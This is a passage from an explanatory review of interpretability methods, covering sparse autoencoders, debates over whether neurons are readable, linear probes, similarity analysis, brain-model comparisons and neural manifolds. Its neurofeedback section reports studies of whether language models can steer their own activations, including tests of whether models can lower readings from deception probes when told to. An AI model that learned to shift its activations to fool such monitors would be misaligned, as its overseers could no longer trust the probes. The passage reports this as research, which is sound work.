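The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the autoencoder could set every feature to zero. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ from infinitely many mixtures of its columns, and there would be no reason to think any of them meaningful. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Training also fixes the length of the columns, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty also lowers the strength of features that really are present, and many newer versions instead use a function $g$ that itself keeps most entries at zero.

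The objective has no term for what the model uses. The three-feature example shows how this can go wrong. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$, which has length 1. The correct description has two active features and a penalty of $2\lambda$. An autoencoder with a spare column in that direction can describe the same activation with one active feature and a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favors listing "1 and 2 together" as a separate feature, and the resulting list depends partly on how many columns the autoencoder has.

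In practice, a broad feature can split into several narrow ones as a sparse autoencoder grows, or stop firing on inputs that a narrower feature covers. The autoencoder's reconstruction also leaves an error that no feature explains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders often failed to recover known features from artificial data. It also found that, on real models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values matched trained ones on the standard scores.

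### Were the neurons readable all along?

An autoencoder is worth this trouble only if the model's own neurons are hard to use, and during 2026 several groups questioned that. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

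$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit averaged out. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves all of the model's preference for the right verb.

A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, which is roughly as few units as a circuit of autoencoder features needs. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to earlier comparisons that treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, though these are no more special than the coordinates of the residual stream. Using the MLP's hidden values, which are the actual neurons, made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating importance closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

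This is good evidence that learned features have no built-in advantage in compactness. It is weaker evidence about legibility, since even a circuit of only 200 neurons could consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, made the larger claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had earlier helped to establish the opposite view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah examined InceptionV1, an early Google image-recognition network, and found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, from which later layers could read it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape found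 in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay.

Cammarata could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He then retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. By his count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. If unrelated things shared neurons because the network lacked room, the small versions should have had the most neurons of that kind. But a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has far fewer things to represent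 than a language model does, so it may never have been short of room in the same way.

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. For comparison, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

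Those figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, the tools and the criteria all changed. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the results look cleaner, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

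Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would call the first and last unrelated. The Jennifer Aniston cell's response to a co-star may be a similar case. But people can connect almost any two things after the fact, so an explanation like this needs a test that it could fail.

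### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports some tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

To test how many activations matter, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later components do with its output, and grouped these patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This analysis also used random directions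 as a baseline.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back simulated activations based on the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

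The 95% is the least impressive of these numbers, because random text is an easy contrast. The description "Colorado" will do well if almost no random passage mentions the American West, even if the neuron responds to mountain states in general. The simulation result is harder to get by luck, since it requires the right strength at the right token and the score depends on the model's own predictions. But it covers only strong activations, and according to the paper, descriptions become less precise as activations weaken.

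testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results hold on. A researcher worried about safety wants to predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does.

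The sparsity figure has been examined most closely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rises.

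| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

One study needs 200 neurons and another needs 286,000 because they preserve different amounts of the model's behavior. Arora and colleagues preserved only the contrast between singular and plural, and averaging kept everything the test sentences had in common. Keeping the loss steady means preserving everything the model predicts about ordinary text. The smaller number is the relevant one for a researcher with a specific question. Anyone who hopes to account for a whole prediction would still have to combine a very long list of neurons into an explanation, even with a description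 of each one.

Two further checks by inneratom-ai concern mixture-of-experts models. The first includes the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The second examines whether a neuron in an expert looks selective because the router has already sorted the text, since the neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends it. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unknown whether this happens in Goodfire's model, but the effect may be weaker there because the router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling.

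Other researchers objected to the scale of the claim. *Media Monitor* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford as calling the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his complaint that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is correct, since knowing what each neuron does is much less than knowing how a few hundred thousand of them produce an answer together. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

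### What a neuron writes, and where

Most of this work describes a neuron by the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what the neuron writes to the residual stream. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the input changes only the size and sign of what it writes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, it is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second.

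In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The work came from the fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that did the most to popularise sparse autoencoders. In a companion post on practical uses, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

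*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, made the case for learned features two months before Cammarata's essay. It starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. It also describes an obstacle that better features wouldn't remove. All components pass information through the residual stream, which is narrow, so two features that never interact can still appear strongly connected in the weights. A researcher who reads a circuit off the weights will therefore find connections that the model doesn't use or that slightly harm it, whether the circuit is made of features or neurons.

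Neurons may be the right unit inside the MLPs, and directions the right unit in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has far less room. In Pythia-1b, the 16 layers have 131,072 MLP neurons between them, and all of them write into a stream of 2,048 numbers. Linsefors also argues that overlap in both places would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. These reasons are mostly theoretical, from someone who has worked on toy models of the question, and they fit what Arora and colleagues found when they moved from the MLP's outputs to its hidden values.

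If that is right, single neurons are a reasonable unit inside an MLP, but measuring the residual stream still requires directions. Directions have problems beyond the fact that some quantities trace out a curve. Researchers usually assume that a feature's direction keeps its meaning at any strength and that adding two directions adds their meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third. A researcher who has tested a direction only on its own and at one strength therefore can't assume that it will have the same meaning at another strength or in combination. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, though, so they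 don't show that the directions a model normally uses do the same.

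## What can decoding and similarity analysis show?

Researchers can avoid choosing between neurons and directions in advance by training a classifier on a layer's whole pattern of activity, so that it learns a weight for each unit from the data. Neuroscientists adopted this approach partly because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can't isolate single nerve cells. It tracks blood oxygen in *voxels*, small cubes of tissue that each contain a huge number of cells. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues showed that they could tell from the pattern across many voxels whether someone was looking at a face, a house or a cat, even after excluding the voxels that responded most to that category. Neuroscientists call this method *multi-voxel pattern analysis*.

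### From voxels to probes

A linear probe on a language model follows the same steps with a different recording.

| Step | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose stimuli with known labels | Pictures of faces and houses | Sentences with singular and plural subjects |
| Record a pattern for each | One number per voxel | One number per unit of a layer |
| Set some stimuli aside | Often a whole scanning run | Often a separate set of sentences |
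| Fit weights on the rest | One weight per voxel | One weight per unit |
| Predict the labels of those set aside | Compare accuracy with chance | Compare accuracy with chance |

The classifier is often a logistic regression, which turns a pattern $x$ into the probability of one of the two labels:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a pattern lies along it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) trained probes of this kind on four open models to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones, acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and true statements from false ones. On average, the probes classified 73.1% of the test sentences correctly.

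A score like that doesn't show that the model uses the information. The residual stream is a running sum, so any information in the starting vector at "keys" stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A probe on layer 12 may therefore be reading something that no component has used since layer 1. The researcher also chose $w$ to fit the labels, and the model may not read along that direction at all.

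Labels are also often correlated with other properties that a decoder can detect instead. A probe for plural subjects could succeed by detecting words that end in "s", and a classifier for brain scans could succeed because one task was harder than the other. Better stimuli can rule out such confounds, but showing that the model uses the information still requires an intervention.

A more basic concern is that the probe may learn the labels itself rather than read them from the model's representations. The residual stream of Pythia-1b has 2,048 coordinates, and with that many weights a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of 2,000 examples perfectly, including a random one. Testing on new sentences exposes this when each sentence has its own label. But when the labels belong to words, the same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe that has memorized their labels will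 do well on both.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label belongs to each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and predicts the random labels with 92% accuracy, while a simpler probe gets 97% and 70%. The first could have memorised most of its answers, so the second is better evidence that the model itself represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found roughly this pattern in a language model of the time, where probes with a hidden layer were much better than linear probes at predicting the random labels but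 hardly any better at identifying parts of speech.

Control tasks help less with properties of whole sentences, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can't memorise the label of a sentence it wasn't trained on, so any probe's accuracy on random labels will be near chance.

### Representational similarity analysis

A probe also requires the researcher to name a property in advance. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, doesn't. It asks which pairs of stimuli evoke similar patterns in one system, and whether the same pairs do so in another. For stimuli $i$ and $j$ with patterns $x_i$ and $x_j$, one common measure of dissimilarity is

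$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

which is zero when the two patterns point the same way. The researcher computes this for every pair, arranges the results in a matrix, does the same for the second system, and correlates the two matrices.

Take four sentences:

- A: The keys are on the table.
- B: The key is on the table.
- C: The dogs are in the garden.
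- D: The dog is in the garden.

They make six pairs. The dissimilarities below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are their ranks.

| Pair | Model | Brain region | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 2 |
| C and D | 0.3 (2) | 0.4 (1) | 2 |
| A and C | 0.7 (3) | 0.6 (3) | 3 |
| B and D | 0.8 (4) | 0.9 (6) | 3 |
| A and D | 0.9 (5) | 0.8 (5) | 4 |
| B and C | 1.0 (6) | 0.7 (4) | 4 |

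The squared differences between the model's ranks and the brain's add up to 10, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.71$$

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six pairs come from only four sentences and so aren't independent. The usual check is to shuffle the order of the sentences in one matrix and recompute the correlation. Four sentences have 24 possible orders, and four of those, including the original, give 0.71 or more, so a correlation this high would come up by chance one time in six. Real studies use far more stimuli, and a hundred sentences give 4,950 pairs.

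This example has another problem, which more stimuli wouldn't fix. The model and the brain region could both be tracking shared words, so their correlation of 0.71 doesn't show that they organise meaning alike. The last column, which counts the positions where the two sentences have different words, correlates with the brain region slightly better, at 0.72.

Rotating all of a model's activation patterns together doesn't change the RSA result, because the dissimilarities between them stay the same. Multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change the result either. This is why RSA can compare 2,048 coordinates with 60,000 voxels without matching each coordinate to a voxel. It is also why RSA can't identify the neurons or directions that carry the information. For example, rotating the three features stored in two dimensions changes what each neuron responds to but not the RSA result.

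*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019 for comparing neural networks, also ignores rotation and overall scale. Put the patterns of one system in a matrix $X$, with a row per sentence and a column per unit, subtract each column's mean, and do the same for the other system's matrix $Y$. Then $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$ contain the similarity of every pair of sentences, and the common linear version of CKA is

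$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA uses the size of the similarities, not just their order as RSA with rank correlation does, so a few unusual sentences or a few directions with very large activations can dominate the result. CKA also counts each sentence's similarity to itself, which inflates the score when there are more units than sentences. For example, two independent sets of random activations, each with 100 sentences and 2,048 units, have an expected CKA of about 0.95. A corrected version leaves out the self-similarities and brings this down to about zero.

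### Predicting a brain from a model

Most recent comparisons of brains with language models use neither measure. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 22 of them relied on encoding models. People read or listen to a text in the scanner, and the researcher runs the same text through a language model and records a layer. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity, so many studies give the regression the model's activations at several delays, typically between two and eight seconds. For each voxel $v$, with measured responses $y_v$, the regression then finds weights that minimise

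$$\lVert y_v - X w_v \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w_v \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which matters because there are often more activations than brain scans. Finally, the researcher predicts the voxel's response to text that wasn't used to fit the regression. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the *brain score*. Many studies express it as a share of the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the highest score possible given the noise in the data.

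An encoding model is thus a linear probe whose labels are brain scans, and it has a probe's weaknesses. The regression can stretch some directions in the activations and discard others, so a layer can get a high brain score from a small part of its activity. RSA, by contrast, counts all of the layer's activity. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that rankings of vision models depend on which of the two methods is used. The freedom to reweight activations also makes it hard to identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments, generated artificial judgments from each, and then refitted the models to those artificial judgments. The model that fit best wasn't always the one that had produced them.

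Encoding models can still show how a network changes as it learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared models of eight sizes with the brain areas that respond to language, at 34 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Brain alignment rose mainly with *formal* competence, meaning knowledge of the rules of language. It was less closely related to *functional* competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning and kept improving throughout training. Alignment also stopped correlating with how well the models predicted the next word once they became better at language than people. If these results hold generally, a brain score from the language areas is a poor measure of the abilities that people now build models for.

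Earlier layers of a language model may resemble human readers more than the final layer does. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it, and people read surprising words more slowly. Several studies found that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times worse than surprisal from small ones, which made large models look less human. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that those studies used only the final layer. They computed surprisal partway through 21 open models with up to 66 billion parameters, applying the final matrix to the residual stream there to get probabilities.

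Surprisal from early layers fitted fast reading best. For eye movements over newspaper articles, surprisal from layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the model improved the regression's fit by 17.8 points, compared with 10.4 for the last fifth. When people pressed a key to see each word of a story, the gains for the same layers were 23.8 and 7.1. Later layers fitted better in a slower task that used the same stories but made people choose between two continuations. There, the gain rose from 1.6 in the first fifth to 31.8 in the last. Internal layers of large models matched the human data at least as well as small models did.

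The results for the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, are less consistent. On one dataset, the first fifth of the layers gave the best match with the plain method, but the last fifth did with a variant that trains a small correction for each layer. A 64-layer model also has more chances of a good match than a 6-layer one, which biases comparisons of best layers in its favor. The contrast between fast and slow reading is still worth following up, because it suggests that a usable but cruder prediction forms early and that later layers revise it.

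### The case for shared structure

Many researchers hope brain scores show more than that two systems carry some of the same information. According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, neural networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they grow and improve. If brains model the same reality, better networks should also resemble brains more. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies they reviewed support this. In one study, brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size. In another, training models to follow instructions raised brain alignment by 6% on average, although a third study found no significant benefit from such training after controlling for size.

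The evidence that larger models have higher alignment is weaker than it looks. A larger model gives the regression more activations, which can raise the score whatever they contain. When one study in the review compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise found that size did not reliably predict alignment once they controlled for the number of features. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, about what a child might hear, already came close to the highest alignment.

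*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) comes closest to a causal test. It trained one set of models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and a matched set that kept its alignment with the brain. Across more than 200 tasks, the misaligned models did worse on the linguistic ones. So the information that predicts brain activity is useful to the model, which a correlation could not have established. This doesn't show that the model and the brain use that information in the same way. Training a model to predict brain responses to language badly presumably damages its information about language, so its grammar would be likely to suffer whether or not the two systems share a method.

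### Passage, position and sentence length

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored best and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. The researchers saw this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Idan Blank was an author of both studies.

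Their main dataset has one scan for each sentence of a short passage. Brain activity drifts slowly, so scans from the same passage resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. This is called *temporal autocorrelation*. The 2021 study had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the training set usually included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. The regression could then score well using only information about which passage a sentence came from.

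Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language. Each passage had its own code, which changed gradually from one sentence to the next. On shuffled data, these codes predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did, and they accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together instead, the layers that had scored best on shuffled data scored worst. On a dataset of people listening to stories, GPT-2 XL predicted none of 60 brain regions better than chance once whole stories were held back for testing.

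With passages kept together, GPT-2 XL still explained a little over 3% of the variance in the main dataset. Feghhi and colleagues then added simple features one group at a time and measured how much of that variance the features could explain.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
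| The same, plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Length and position also accounted for nearly all of an untrained GPT-2 XL's predictive ability, which had been a puzzle. The nonlinear function in its MLPs gives every token's vector a slight positive shift, so summing over the tokens gives a larger total for longer sentences. Position information comes from the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, because these vectors differ between places even when they are random.

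Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that position and *word rate*, the number of words in a given stretch of time, performed competitively with trained models on these datasets. They also found that the way researchers extract activations can favour one type of model over another.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier draft in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed about the shuffling but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field over it. His spot check of papers he knew, which he admits was a biased selection, suggested that most had kept neighbouring data together or tested on new stories. Many fMRI studies since 2016 had also controlled for word rate. Some results that disappeared in the reanalysis have been found in other data. For example, models that predicted the next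 word better also had better brain scores in recordings from about 100 people, whereas the disputed datasets had ten, five and five participants. He also found those datasets odd because they included single scans taken after isolated sentences, while other groups use hours of continuous speech.

Both sides seem partly right. Language models predict brain activity in careful studies, but the claims that rested on these three datasets have lost most of their support. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that contextual features might matter much more in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. It is still unclear how much of the remaining alignment comes from anything more complex than the meanings of individual words.

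*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Some layers predicted it better than others, but neither the models' surprisal nor a measure of how far each layer compresses its information followed the same pattern across layers. This is evidence against prediction or compression as the source of the alignment. Stable correspondences between word meanings remain a plausible explanation.

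### What a brain score says about the model

A brain score is of limited use for understanding a model because it gives one number for a whole layer and doesn't show what information produced it. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) investigated that information in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*. They predicted brain activity from *attributions*, which estimate how much each recent word contributed to the model's next prediction, instead of from activations. They used attributions from three models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and brain scans of 147 people listening to stories. The attributions predicted brain activity beyond what sound and word rate explained.

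They then repeated this for each layer separately. In early layers, the attributions depended more on the type of word and aligned best with auditory areas. In the last layer, the attributions mostly reflected position, but they still aligned with large parts of the cortex. Two layers can thus both align with the brain while carrying quite different information, and the last layer carries much the same kind of information that made the untrained network look brain-like.

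The failures of an encoding model may be more informative than its successes. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the brain responses that GPT-2 XL predicted badly and found two main themes, social and emotional understanding and everyday physical knowledge. The brain data thus pointed to something the model lacked, and the researchers could check this by training the model further on those themes, which improved its predictions. The texts were all narratives, though, and GPT-2 XL is a very old model.

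### Turning a direction into a signal

In a *neurofeedback* experiment, a person tries to make a circle on a screen grow. A classifier computes the circle's size from the person's brain activity, but nobody tells the person the rule. With practice, people can still learn to change the activity. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. Their study combines decoding with the new question of whether the model itself can use what a probe reads.

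They chose a direction in one layer, averaged the activations over the tokens of a sentence, and gave the sentence the label 1 if it lay further along the direction than the median sentence, and 0 otherwise. The prompt contained up to 256 sentences with their labels, all of them descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. There were three tasks:

- **Reporting.** The model sees a new sentence and has to give its label.
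- **Explicit control.** The model has to write a sentence that would get a certain label.
- **Implicit control.** The researchers supply the sentence, and the model has to shift its activations towards the label while processing it. This is possible in principle because attention lets the activations depend on the instructions as well as on the sentence.

One direction came from a probe for morality. The others were *principal components*, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, from the 1st to the 512th. In Llama 3.1 8B, reports became more accurate with more examples. They were most accurate for the morality direction and more accurate for high-ranking components than for low-ranking ones, but always much less accurate than a classifier with full access to the activations. Control followed a similar pattern. It was much weaker when the researchers supplied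 the sentence, and it generally increased with model size.

Ji-An and colleagues also checked whether asking the model to control one direction moved that direction more than the others. It did for the tested components up to the 32nd, but not for the 128th or the 512th. They estimate that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions in a residual stream of 4,096. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven components.

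Aoki and colleagues object that none of this requires access to the activations. The model could infer from the labeled examples, as an outsider could, that label 1 goes with kind behaviour, and then just write something kind. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the model may have been preparing to write a kind one, and that preparation would show in its activations. The same objection applies to the reporting task. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) addressed it in a related task by altering a model's internal state while leaving the text unchanged. The model's reports changed, so they depended at least partly on that state. This is evidence that the model can monitor its internal state, but not that it can control it.

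To test control, Aoki and colleagues had the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 from a probe, with no hint of what the probe measured. The score rewarded one label in some sessions, rewarded the opposite label in others, and was random in the rest. For sentiment, the probe's reading tended to rise in all three conditions. The two opposite rewards led to significantly different results in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the differences were small and appeared mostly with one model and one dataset.

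*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations more directly by having one model write sentences that were scored using another model's activations. If a model has special access to its own activations, it should be better at moving its own score than another equally capable model is. Over 20 turns, Google's Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had probably just learned which sentences score well.

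With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. Two Qwen models and Gemma-4-31B showed some, but their scores differed by only 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. Neurofeedback can train people to control a single nerve cell, but Ji-An and colleagues point out that this takes hours or days and probably changes the connections between cells, whereas these models had only a conversation and fixed parameters. Baldelli and colleagues used probes for deception and similar concepts as the score. No model lowered its average score across the probes when told to, but the readings for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over the conversation, whatever the feedback.

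## What does the geometry of a model's activity reveal?

RSA uses the geometric arrangement of a layer's activity patterns only to compare two systems. Neuroscientists also study this arrangement for its own sake. They treat the activity of $N$ cells at one moment as a point in $N$-dimensional space, and study the surface that the points trace as something in the world changes. This surface is called a *neural manifold*.

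The best-known example is the sense of direction in mammals. Each *head direction cell* fires most when the animal faces one direction. A small turn of the head slightly changes the firing of many cells, and a full turn brings the activity back to where it began. The points therefore form a closed loop, however many cells the researcher records. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues found this ring in mice without using any information about where the animals were facing. The activity stayed on the ring during REM sleep, when the head wasn't turning, which is good evidence that the circuit itself produces the shape.

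### Counting dimensions and separable classes

The ring has one *intrinsic* dimension, because a single number, the angle, gives any position on it. But it bends, so it takes up at least two dimensions of the space of activity. Researchers often measure how many dimensions activity takes up from its principal components. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the *participation ratio* is

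$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4, and a single nonzero variance gives 1. Variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give $10^2 / 34$, or about 2.9, because the activity extends in four dimensions but two of them account for 80% of the variance.

*Manifold capacity* measures how easily a later stage could tell classes apart. A class's manifold is the set of all activations that belong to it, such as those produced by sentences with a plural subject. The capacity is the number of classes per dimension that a linear readout can separate. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) computes it for two classes. It randomly projects the activations and finds the smallest number of dimensions, $N^*$, in which a linear readout can separate the classes. The capacity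 is then $\alpha = 2/N^*$.

If two classes have one activation each, at right angles, their projections onto a random line land on opposite sides of zero half the time. One dimension is therefore enough to separate the classes half the time, so $N^* = 1$ and the capacity $\alpha$ is 2. If each class has two activations, with all four at right angles, a random line rarely separates the classes, but a random plane does so half the time, so $N^* = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$. With 128 such activations in each class, the capacity is only 2/128, or about 0.016. If each class then shrinks to a single point, the capacity returns to 2. A linear probe with access to all the dimensions would classify the activations perfectly in all these cases, so its accuracy couldn't distinguish them.

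### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when a line is full

The most complete study of a manifold in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict the breaks too, but its input doesn't indicate how many characters each token has. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability.

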